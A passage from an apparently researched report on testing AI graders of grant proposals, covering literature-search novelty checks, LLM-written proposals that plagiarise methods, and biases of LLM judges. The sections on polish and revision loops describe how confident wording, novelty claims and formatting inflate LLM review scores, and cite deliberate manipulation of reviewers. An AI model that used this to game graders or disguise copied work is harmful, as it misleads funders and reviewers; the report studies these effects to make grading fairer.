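The claim's novelty score is 1 minus this, or 0.39. The average can hide a decisive match. If the search returned ten papers, one fully covering the claim and nine unrelated, coverage would be 0.5. Ten papers that each partly covered the claim (a rating of 3) would also give 0.5, although no paper would have done the work before. ClaimNov therefore supplements the score by giving the matched claims and the earlier papers' abstracts to a stronger model, which decides whether the claim is novel and names the paper responsible.

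Finally, the grader reports the closest earlier work and quotes the passages that match. *NoveltyScope* checks each quotation against a stored copy of the source, which would catch invented ones. The report should also describe the kind of overlap, since a funder might reject a duplicate but fund an incremental change. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) sorts reviewers' objections into duplicates, substantial overlaps and incremental changes. The search prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* also has the model state how confident it is that it covered the relevant literature.

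The grader may have to repeat these steps several times, since reading one paper often reveals the search term needed to find the next. Patent examiners also alternate between searching, refining their queries and reading earlier patents in full, according to *Novel or Not?* (2026).

### Why a clean search proves less than a match

One matching paper refutes a proposal's claim to be first. Finding no match makes the claim more likely to be true but doesn't prove it, partly because indexes may not include very recent papers yet.

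Suppose that half of all proposals have already been done by someone, and that a search finds such work 80% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, 50 have prior work, and the search finds it for 40 and misses it for 10. The other 50 have none. The search therefore comes back clean for 60 proposals, and 10 of those have prior work after all:

chance of prior work after a clean search = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.60 = 1/6

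The search has usefully cut the chance that a proposal isn't novel from one in two to one in six, but a funder that marked all 60 proposals "confirmed novel" would still be wrong about ten of them.

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If it independently found 80% of the remaining prior work, 2 of the 52 clean results, or about 4%, would still have prior work that neither search found. But both searches would probably miss a paper in Portuguese or an unpublished thesis.

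The example also assumes that the search never reports a false match. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the new proposals, 5 of its 45 reported matches would be wrong. A funder should therefore have someone read the matching paper before rejecting a proposal.

### How often a search finds a known paper

The 80% figure is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) tested whether a search system could find a specific published paper from a description of its idea. The test used 30 descriptions, ten at each of three levels of detail, and counted a search as successful if the system's five results included the paper.

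| Description | Idea2Prior | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Less detailed | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Short and vague | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| All | 53% | 43% | 37% |

With only ten descriptions per level of detail, differences between the systems could easily be due to chance, and one of ChatGPT's successes was credited under the study's counting rules rather than observed. The effect of detail is clearer, and it suggests giving the search a full description of the method instead of a short summary. The systems also returned very different papers, with two systems' lists sharing between 6% and 34% of their places, depending on the pair and the level of detail.

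Idea2Prior's 90% counts results from rerunning searches that had failed for technical reasons. Before the reruns, it had found only five of the ten papers. A funder that saw only "no prior work found" couldn't tell a thorough search from a failed one, so the grader should report failed searches separately.

### Disguised borrowing

Search is hardest when the proposal describes someone else's method in new words. Language models sometimes write such proposals without being asked to. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents on language processing were plagiarised and to look for the sources. They then asked the people who wrote the suspected source papers to confirm the match.

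The source papers' authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either copied a method step by step or took a significant part of it from two or three earlier papers, without credit. Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached, there were 18 such documents (36%). One document proposed a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. This was a published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under another name, and the rest of the method matched step by step. Experts in an earlier study had scored the same document for novelty without noticing the copying, probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source.

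Telling experts to presume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the experts' scores by at least two points out of five, and the 24% reflects the lowered scores. The documents came from older models, and newer models may borrow from existing work more or less often. But an applicant who uses a model to draft a method could submit someone else's work without knowing it.

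Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new proposals, then checked whether two models could identify the proposals as copies.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal and the model's own memory | 1% | 33% |

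Both models usually recognised a copy when given the original. If they recognised it equally often after finding the original themselves, their searches found it about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o, so finding the paper was the main difficulty. GPT-4o had also written the disguises, which may have helped it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism service, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies Gupta and Pruthi tested. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these tools would wrongly flag an original one.

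These detection rates can replace the assumed 80% in the earlier calculation.

| Share of existing prior work that the search finds | Chance of prior work after a clean search, if half of proposals have it | The same, if one in five has it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Idea2Prior, detailed descriptions) | 9% | 2% |
| 80% (assumed) | 17% | 5% |
| 69% (GPT-4o, disguised copies) | 24% | 7% |
| 53% (Idea2Prior, all descriptions) | 32% | 10% |
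| 20% (Idea2Prior, vague descriptions) | 44% | 17% |

A funder can estimate how often its search finds prior work by rewriting some recent papers in its field as proposals and counting how many of the originals the search finds. The share of proposals that have prior work matters just as much but is harder to estimate.

### Tests of complete checkers

Liu and colleagues report much better results for ClaimNov. They took 95 outstanding papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference, all too recent to be in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote each paper as four increasingly disguised proposals. The most heavily disguised ones started from a different theory and replaced exact numbers with general statements. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 proposals (97%) and named the right source for 366 of them.

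To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues also included 400 machine-generated ideas that matched nothing in the earlier literature they supplied and that other researchers later published, at least in part. ClaimNov wrongly rejected 1.5% of these, and the model that makes its final decision rejected 11.8% when it worked without the claim-by-claim comparison. Among the seven existing checkers in the study, those that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most good ideas.

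Proposals normally combine new and established work, so a checker that rejects a whole proposal over one familiar method would be useless to a funder. To test whether checkers make this mistake, Liu and colleagues inserted one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov kept 91 of the resulting proposals, and the best existing checker kept 76.

However, the disguise test made the search easy because each source paper was in a collection of at most 20 papers. In live use, ClaimNov could recognise only the source papers that a search of the whole literature found. If that search found 77% of them, as GPT-4o's appears to have done in Gupta and Pruthi's test, ClaimNov would catch about 75% of copies rather than 97%. Real searches would also return many more near-matches, which could cause more false alarms.

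Afzal and colleagues compared their checker with human reviewers on 182 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The checker reached the same overall conclusion about novelty as a reviewer in 75% of cases, whereas two reviewers of the same paper agreed in 63%. But GPT-4.1 wrote the checker's assessments, rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments as single assessments, and judged whether the two agreed, so it may have favoured reasoning like its own. Afzal and colleagues had also studied these 182 papers when they designed the checker's instructions.

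The checker judged a paper's novelty more favourably than the reviewer did in 16% of cases and less favourably in 3%. Its instructions, which told it to verify each paper's claims independently, raised its agreement with reviewers from 25% with a simple prompt to 72%. Later additions, including a map of the surrounding research, contributed little.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) found much less benefit from searching. The study compared highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised for their originality with two groups of less novel ideas: poorly rated papers whose reviewers had disputed their originality, and ideas from an older Claude model. Six model judges assessed the ideas with and without five related abstracts. The abstracts helped some judges by up to 16 points, made no clear difference to others and sometimes made the results worse.

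A stronger search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web without limit, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the mix of human and machine-generated ideas. The older Claude Opus 4.6, given only five abstracts, scored 0.89 at about a tenth of the cost. Two purpose-built checkers also did worse than the cheapest simple prompt. One came from the AI Scientist, which Sakana.ai promotes as automating the whole research process (*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, 2025). In Gupta and Pruthi's study, three of the ten AI Scientist papers that experts examined were copied or heavily borrowed.

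Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases where adding the abstracts changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one, the model had rightly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. In another, it had correctly described an idea as a broad mix of known parts, but then took the absence of the whole mix from any of the five papers as proof that the idea was novel. Instructions could address both errors by requiring the grader to say whether a single paper contains the whole claim, and to keep any objection it had before searching.

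The results differ partly because the studies tested different things. Liu and colleagues asked whether a particular paper already contains the proposal's contributions, which retrieved text can settle. Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference. An idea can be too obvious for that even if nobody has published it, so a search may not reveal the problem. Their highly rated papers were also better than the others in most respects, so a model could score well by recognising quality without knowing the literature. The search-equipped judge in Bao and colleagues' study, which agreed with scientists on 61% of pairs, had to make a similar judgment. A funder should trust a search-based checker more when it identifies a paper that did the same thing than when it gives a novelty score.

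### An automatic novelty score for UKRI applications

UKRI has tried measuring the novelty of real applications automatically. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) covers a scheme for interdisciplinary research. It compared each application's title and summary with the 50 most similar earlier publications, drawn from more than 200 million. A model trained on the papers behind Nobel prizes then scored how original the application looked.

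Applications to the pilot scored higher on average than projects that UKRI had funded through three other interdisciplinary schemes. They averaged 0.026 against 0.011 in the first round and 0.045 against 0.028 in the second, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance. When the evaluators compared each application only with similar funded projects, the applications' odds of being in the high-novelty group were 1.55 times those of the funded projects in the first round and 2.32 times in the second. The report's summary presents the second result as a finding about awards, but it covers all applications.

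This analysis compares groups, so it can't show whether panels preferred the applications with higher automatic scores. There were too few awards to test the indicator on successful applications. In the first round, panellists agreed only weakly when they scored a criterion that combined advancement, novelty and timeliness. The intra-class correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 across the 13 panels (Davé, Martin and colleagues, 2026, technical annexes), so even a good indicator of novelty might have matched the scores poorly.

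The method also excluded 22 first-round applications for which it couldn't find 50 sufficiently similar earlier publications. Some of these may have had unusual summaries, but a funder looking for novelty would want to examine applications with few close predecessors. The UK government has also run a global competition to find and validate AI-driven indicators of novelty.

### Searching without giving the idea away

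A good search query can disclose the idea it is meant to check. For example, the query "earthworms basalt nitrous oxide pasture" contains most of what a rival would need, and the company that runs the search engine may keep a record of it. Searching by meaning can reveal more, because the grader may send a whole claim or summary to an outside service. Removing the applicant's name doesn't help much, because the text still discloses the idea.

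A funder can reduce the risk by running a broad search and checking the results offline. For example, it could download every abstract on nitrous oxide from grassland, then use a local model to search them for basalt and earthworms. The outside service would learn only that someone is interested in grassland emissions. But this search would miss the volcanologists' paper on ash, and broadening it enough to include that paper would mean downloading far more abstracts.

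A funder can avoid outside queries by keeping a copy of a large literature index on its own computers. *NoveltyScope* notes that any local collection limits the result to the papers it contains. A copy from March won't include a competitor's paper from June, so the report should give the date of the copy. Liu and colleagues also tested on closed collections, but ClaimNov sent the text to commercial models. A funder restricted to small offline models would have to measure those models' performance separately.

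Applicants can search the literature freely because they are entitled to disclose their own ideas. A funder could ask the soil chemist to list her searches, their dates and the three closest papers, and to explain how her project differs from each. She has an incentive not to search thoroughly, but an offline grader could compare her proposal with the papers she lists, and a specialist reviewer could name any close papers she omitted.

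## Testing whether the grader rewards polish

An applicant can have a language model polish a proposal in minutes without changing the research. If that alone raises the grade, funding depends partly on wording. The test is whether the grader gives a higher score to the more polished of two versions of a proposal that describe exactly the same research.

To test whether polish itself raises a proposal's grade, the tester has to change the wording and the research separately. Comparing polished and plain proposals from different applicants isn't enough, because good researchers may also write well.

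### A two-by-two test

Suppose a funder writes two versions of the basalt project. In the strong version, the soil chemist asks whether earthworms cause the drop in emissions, includes untreated plots and calculates how many plots she needs. In the weak version, she repeats a published trial without untreated plots or a calculation. An editor then writes up each version in polished prose and again in plain but correct prose, and a second person checks that no facts have changed. The grader scores each of the four texts ten times. These averages are invented.

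| Criterion | Strong, polished | Strong, plain | Weak, polished | Weak, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Completeness | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

For novelty, the two effects are

effect of polish = ((4.9 − 4.4) + (4.6 − 4.1)) / 2 = 0.5

effect of content = ((4.9 − 4.6) + (4.4 − 4.1)) / 2 = 0.3

This grader gives more credit for polish than for a new question, so it scores the polished repeat of an old trial (4.6) above the plainly written new idea (4.4). It does better on completeness, where strong content raises the score by 0.7 and polish raises it by 0.3, and both strong versions score higher than both weak ones.

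Polish also seems to raise the weak version's completeness score (by 0.4) more than the strong version's (by 0.2), as if good prose hid the missing items. But if single scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between these effects has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance. The overall effects of polish and content have standard errors of about 0.13. More runs would reduce these errors, but the funder would learn about only this one project, so it would be better to repeat the test on 20 old proposals.

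Polish can fairly raise the clarity grade, because good wording can help a reader understand the plan. If an ecologist can describe the experiment correctly after reading the polished text but not after reading the plain one, the extra half point is deserved. If she does equally well with both, the grader is rewarding style. This is a real concern, because the graders that Thorne and colleagues tested almost never detected unclear passages. Polish should not affect the novelty grade, because the question and method are the same in both texts. Nor should it affect the completeness grade if both texts contain the same facts.

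### Confident and cautious wording

Nearly all the controlled experiments on wording use finished papers, mostly in machine learning, so applying their findings to proposals is an extrapolation. Wording could affect scores more for proposals, which have no results for the grader to judge, but this is a guess.

The clearest results are about confident wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions to sound more confident or more cautious without changing the claims. Six models reviewed each version and scored it from 1 to 10. All six preferred the confident versions, but to very different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. The confident and cautious versions scored higher for 20% and 8% of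 papers with GPT-5.5, and for 36% and 27% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The average gap for Claude was only 0.4 points, slightly less than the typical variation between its repeated reviews of the same paper, but it still changed decisions near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 3%.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for caution rather than a reward for confidence. The cautious versions scored lower than the originals with all six models, while the confident versions scored clearly higher than the originals with only two. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also added hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") to the confident versions, which lowered the scores from all three models they tried. Adding emphatic words to the cautious versions did not reliably raise their scores.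 The cautious versions were unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. They also did worst on an automatic check of whether the text still made the same claims, so part of the penalty may have been for making weaker claims.

A penalty for caution would be awkward in grading proposals, since nobody knows yet how the research will turn out. Suppose the soil chemist writes that the effect of basalt "may be too small to detect in a dry year". A funder that asks applicants to identify risks wants that sentence, but a grader might lower her score for it. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which describes a tool for generating research ideas, calls this kind of penalty an "honesty tax". The tool's developers removed notes about unresolved design choices from its ideas before judging, because ideas from other sources had no such notes.

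How closely the writing resembled a native English speaker's made little difference. The six models' average scores for the two versions differed by at most 0.1. To check that their test could have detected a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to style. These models then preferred the native-sounding version two to seven times as often as the other. A funder can add the same check to a two-by-two test. If the grader's scores don't change even when it is told to reward style, the polished and plain texts are probably too similar to test for a preference.

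### Which kinds of wording matter

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 edit 120 conference submissions to strengthen or weaken one of six features of wording at a time. Five models reviewed the edited papers on a ten-point scale. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score.

| Feature of the text | Strengthened | Weakened | Gap |
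|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical vocabulary and formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap is more informative than either change alone, because a model had rewritten both versions. Changing the emphasis on evidence or the claims of novelty moved the scores for the paper's contribution and soundness more than its score for presentation. The graders were therefore treating wording as a sign of merit, which is unfair. However, the rewriting models could also change captions, tables and how results were presented, so the content may not have stayed entirely the same.

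Not all the graders responded the same way. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave rewritten papers lower scores on average than the originals. It is unsafe to assume that a new grader has the same weakness or strength as one that others have tested.

A much larger study of published articles is consistent with the result on novelty claims. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched 99,245 abstracts for 282 phrases such as "study provides new". About 17% of the abstracts contained one, and these scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher than the rest on a four-point scale, depending on the broad research area. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. Abstracts that claim novelty may also describe more novel work, so the difference alone doesn't show that the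 phrases raised the scores. The experiment by Li and colleagues makes it more likely that the phrases contributed.

In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), abstracts that were longer and harder to read tended to get higher ChatGPT scores. In many fields, these features correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with experts' scores. Among 500 articles in clinical medicine, sentence length had a rank correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with the scores Thelwall gave the articles. But when Li and colleagues made the language of a paper more or less sophisticated, the scores barely changed. Complex sentences may tend to appear alongside something else that ChatGPT scores highly, such as technical methods. If so, replacing short words with long ones would make a proposal harder to read without raising its score.

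### Length, formatting and references

The evidence on length is also mostly correlational, and a longer abstract may contain more information. Formatting has a clearer effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of general answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown (simple codes for headings, lists and bold type). Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted answers, and this bias was larger than any preference for length. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Formatting may help human readers a little, but evidently not enough to justify the models' preference.

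*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge may favour an answer that cites research or experts, even if the references are irrelevant or invented. In a small study, *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025), three commercial writing tools scored education proposals written by or with GPT. Two proposals tied for the highest average, 86.67 out of 100, but only 39% of the references in one of them were correct. Two other proposals had no reference errors and scored no higher. These tools assess writing rather than research, so their scores may have been reasonable for that purpose, but a funder couldn't use them to judge whether a proposal was well supported.

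*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) may be the controlled test closest to proposal grading, because it uses complete research ideas instead of papers. It varies how the ideas are presented while holding their substance fixed, and it also reports that style biases the model judges.

### Machine rewriting and self-preference

Many applicants will ask a model to improve the whole text. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave 60 conference papers to one of two GPT models, along with an earlier machine review, and asked for a single rewrite. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across three graders and four sets of instructions. The rewrites contained more emphatic words such as "robust", but also more hedges, so they were not simply more confident. A few of the edits added interpretations that the results didn't support,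 which a careful reviewer should have marked down.

The two GPT graders raised their scores more than the Claude grader did. Baumann and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or by models from the same family. But GPT models wrote all the rewrites, so the GPT graders may just respond more to any rewrite. To separate these explanations, a tester needs rewrites from at least two model families and graders from each, as in this invented example.

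| Grader | Applicant's own text | Rewrite by model A | Rewrite by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Model B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Model A gives everything higher scores than model B does, which reflects leniency rather than self-preference. It scores its own rewrite 0.1 points above model B's, while model B scores the two equally, so self-preference averages 0.05 points. Both graders score either rewrite 0.4 to 0.5 points above the applicant's text. If the funder used model B to grade proposals polished with model A, almost all of the advantage from polishing would remain.

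Research on self-preference suggests that this pattern is realistic. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text beyond a general preference for machine-written text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that model judges give higher ratings to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. This could explain the general preference, since text from one model may well be predictable to another.

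Other results are less uniform. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but almost none in older Claude models, and one small Llama model marked its own text down. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many such measurements don't separate bias from quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. The type of judgment may matter too, since it is easier to check whether a review mentions a particular error than whether an idea is promising. Zubeldia and colleagues had models decide whether machine-written reviews had caught a planted error, and found no preference for reviews from the judge's own model family large enough to inflate the results.

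Comparisons between human-written and machine-written papers need the same care. In one analysis in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), model reviewers' scores exceeded human reviewers' scores by 2.2 points for papers written with a model's help and by 1.6 points for other papers. The difference could come from favouritism or from score compression, since a grader that gives every paper about a 7 will exceed the human scores most on the papers that humans rated lowest. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, machine-generated submissions got lower AI scores than human-written ones, but they may have been worse papers. Only a test that holds the research fixed can distinguish a preference for machine prose from a judgment of the work.

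### Whether human reviewers reward polish too

Wording can affect human reviewers' ratings too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstracts somewhat lower when the English sounds less native. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined manuscripts from three online archives. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication for manuscripts written without a model, but a worse chance for those written with a model's help. Complex prose may once have been a rough sign of careful work, but it stops being one when anyone can produce it on request.

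The best evidence from real proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Northwestern University. It covers about 5,700 confidential submissions from two large universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funders of basic science and medical research, and about 131,000 public awards. The researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from 2021 with those in machine-rewritten copies, and used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract a model had modified. From 2023, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of model use and one where the estimated share centred on roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

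Qian and colleagues measured distinctiveness by how far each abstract was in meaning from those the same agency had funded the year before. They compared proposals by the same researcher so that differences in talent or usual topic wouldn't distort the result. At both agencies, among both submissions and awards, projects were less distinctive when model involvement was higher. Awards at the upper quartile of involvement were less distinctive than those at the lower quartile, by about five percentile points at NSF and about four at NIH. NIH submissions at the upper quartile were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the lower quartile. At NSF, involvement had no clear relationship with funding.

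The study doesn't show that NIH reviewers were rewarding polish. Researchers choose when to use a model, and they may use it more for safe projects that already fit the agency's priorities. Those projects would look less distinctive and might win more often however they were written. Researchers might also use a model most when revising a rejected proposal, which could have improved for other reasons. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations, not as effects of using a model. The Times Higher Education headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), presents the correlation with originality as an effect.

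Wording alone probably doesn't explain the fall in distinctiveness. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, the abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed. This suggests that the later proposals differed in substance, and the NIH panels may have been responding to that. In comments to Northwestern University, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may favour incremental, executable projects and that models help applicants write proposals for such projects. Funded NIH projects with more model involvement led to about 5% more early publications, though not to more highly cited ones, which would fit this explanation.

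The study did not find the same effect at NSF, but this is only weak evidence that reviewers don't simply like machine polish. It had only about 1,600 NSF submissions and could have missed a small effect. To settle the matter, a funder would have to repeat the two-by-two test with people as the graders, sending polished and plain versions of the same proposals to randomly chosen reviewers.

### Revising a draft until the grade rises

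Applicants who can run a grader can revise a draft, grade it, and repeat. Some of the resulting increase in score is luck. Suppose the soil chemist makes five versions that deserve the same grade, scores each once, and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, that version will score about 0.6 points above its true average, an advantage that disappears when somebody grades it again.

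Applicants who start with a bad grade can also mistake luck for improvement. Li and colleagues found that low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall. The lowest scores usually rose even when the rewrite played down the evidence. A very low score is partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be higher whatever the applicant does. The soil chemist should grade her original draft several times before deciding that a revision has helped.

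Real improvements in wording raise scores further, but the gains soon level off. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 strengthen all six features of a paper at once, scores rose by an average of 0.29 points under ordinary grading instructions. A second round brought the total gain to 0.41, and a third added little. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, three rounds gained only 0.08. Giving the rewriter a machine review before the second round worked no better than repeating the rewrite without one. Deliberate attempts to manipulate graders can raise scores more. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) gained an average of 1.21 points out of 10 without changing the papers' methods or results.

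Other loops change the research as well, which makes a rising grade harder to interpret. *HLER* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out economics studies and revise the papers in response to an AI reviewer. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal analysis by 1.4, but novelty rose by only 0.3. An accurate grader should give roughly this pattern of scores, since the revisions added checks and explanations but no new idea. A funder that looked only at the overall score would miss how little the idea had changed.

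The reviewer's most common request was for more robustness checks. Meeting that request in a paper means running the checks, but in a proposal it is enough to promise them. If a grader complains that the basalt plan has no statistical analysis, the soil chemist can spend five minutes adding a confident paragraph that describes one. She may have improved the project, or promised something that neither she nor her student knows how to do. It is therefore easier to raise the grade without improving the research for a proposal than for a paper.

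Experiments on research plans don't yet show whether rising machine scores mean better plans or only plans with more of the features the grader rewards. In *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a system produced successive generations of proposals, and their average machine scores rose until the fourth generation and then levelled off. The scores rose on two different review forms, but a language model filled in both.

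*AppliedScientist* (2026) makes a stronger case that such loops can help. An AI system repeatedly revised 30 papers in response to an AI reviewer. Only 12 of the originals scored at least 6, but all 30 papers did at their best revision. Scores from a second automated reviewer, whose comments the system never received, also rose when the first round of feedback came from human reviews. The study takes this as evidence of real gains. But counting each paper's best revision lets chance raise the scores, and the two automated reviewers may both favor machine-written prose. *LLM-REVal* (2025) is more reassuring on the second point, because human evaluations also improved after rounds of machine review and revision.

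The loop can make proposals more alike, which no single applicant would notice. Baumann and colleagues found that one round of machine rewriting raised the average similarity among their 60 papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%. Qian and colleagues found that rewriting barely changed distinctiveness, but they measured the distance from previously funded projects, using a tool designed for scientific content, while Baumann and colleagues compared the rewritten texts with each other. Both findings could hold if rewriting makes texts sound alike without moving their subjects closer to what an agency has funded. Repeated revision could change the subjects too, if applicants drop whatever lowers their grades.

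Applicants can protect themselves by keeping a second grader out of the loop and recording what changes in the research. These figures are invented.

| Draft | Grader used for revision | Grader kept aside | Change to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Calculates how many plots are needed |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | None |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | None |

The soil chemist's second draft was a real improvement. Her later drafts scored higher only with the grader she was writing for, so she should stop revising unless a colleague finds them easier to follow. The second grader should come from another company, but models seem to reward some of the same things, so a human reader is a better check.

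### Making the grade depend less on polish

Telling the grader to ignore style is the easiest countermeasure, but it seems to do little. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with strict instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effects of wording did not consistently shrink. The gap between strong and weak emphasis on the evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72. The strict instructions lowered scores for both polished and plain versions, which does not help a funder rank them fairly.

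It is better to remove differences in presentation before grading. Ordinary software can strip out bold type and decorative headings, which should remove much of the formatting bias at no cost. *ResearchStudio-Idea* converts every idea to the same three parts: a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words. This controls for length and layout, but an idea's confident or cautious tone could survive the conversion. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* proposes a module that describes each idea's style to the judge and warns it about the likely bias. Given how little the strict instructions achieved, a funder should test such a warning before relying on it.

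A more thorough approach is to grade a plain-language summary or a list of claims. For the basalt project, the list might give the question, the number of treated and untreated plots, the sampling dates, the reason for the sample size and the closest earlier study. It would leave out adjectives and claims to be first. Hedges that state a real risk should stay, since removing them would change the content. The funder could ask applicants to fill in the list as a form, or have a model extract it with a quotation from the proposal for each item.

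Summarizing a proposal as a list can lose something that matters, as summarizing seems to have done in Huang and Zhou's study of conference papers. The model may also fix flaws in the proposal as it summarizes, for example by adding a control group that the applicant forgot. A summary can't be used to judge clarity, because it replaces the text that the reader has to understand. The grader should therefore score clarity from the original document, and score completeness and novelty from the list, checking the original for any item that seems to be missing.

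The funder can test whether the list works by running the two-by-two test on lists made from the four basalt texts. If the list works, the effect of polish on novelty should fall from 0.5 to nearly zero, while the effect of content should stay at 0.3 or rise. If both effects shrink, making the lists has removed part of the research along with the wording.

A grader that agrees with human reviewers still needs this test. Of the six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with human scores on the original papers, more closely than the humans agreed with each other, but its scores also favored confident wording the most.

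## Comparing the grader with human reviewers on the same proposals

Before comparing a grader's scores with reviewers' scores on old applications, a funder needs to know how well one reviewer's scores match another's.

### How far reviewers agree

*Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) examines applications to the ESRC. The working-paper version, Jerrim's *Peer-review of grant proposals* (2019), covers 4,000 proposals and 15,000 reviews, and finds a correlation of only 0.2 between different reviewers' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers would agree on which of two random proposals is better about 56% of the time. One negative review was associated with a fall in the chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers rated the proposal highly.

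Some of those reviewers had been suggested by the applicants. They gave generous scores that didn't correlate with the independent reviewers' scores, so anyone testing a grader should leave them out of the comparison.

In 2018, Pier and colleagues found low agreement among reviewers who scored the same applications to the National Institutes of Health. Thelwall and colleagues cite this result as evidence that experts disagree sharply, but all of the applications had already won funding, and good proposals are harder to rank than proposals of mixed quality.

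Agreement among human reviewers varies between funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intra-class correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who score applications for EU fellowships, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Uniformly good proposals can also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. If every score falls between 85 and 95 out of 100, two reviewers can't differ by more than ten points on any proposal, even if their rankings are unrelated.

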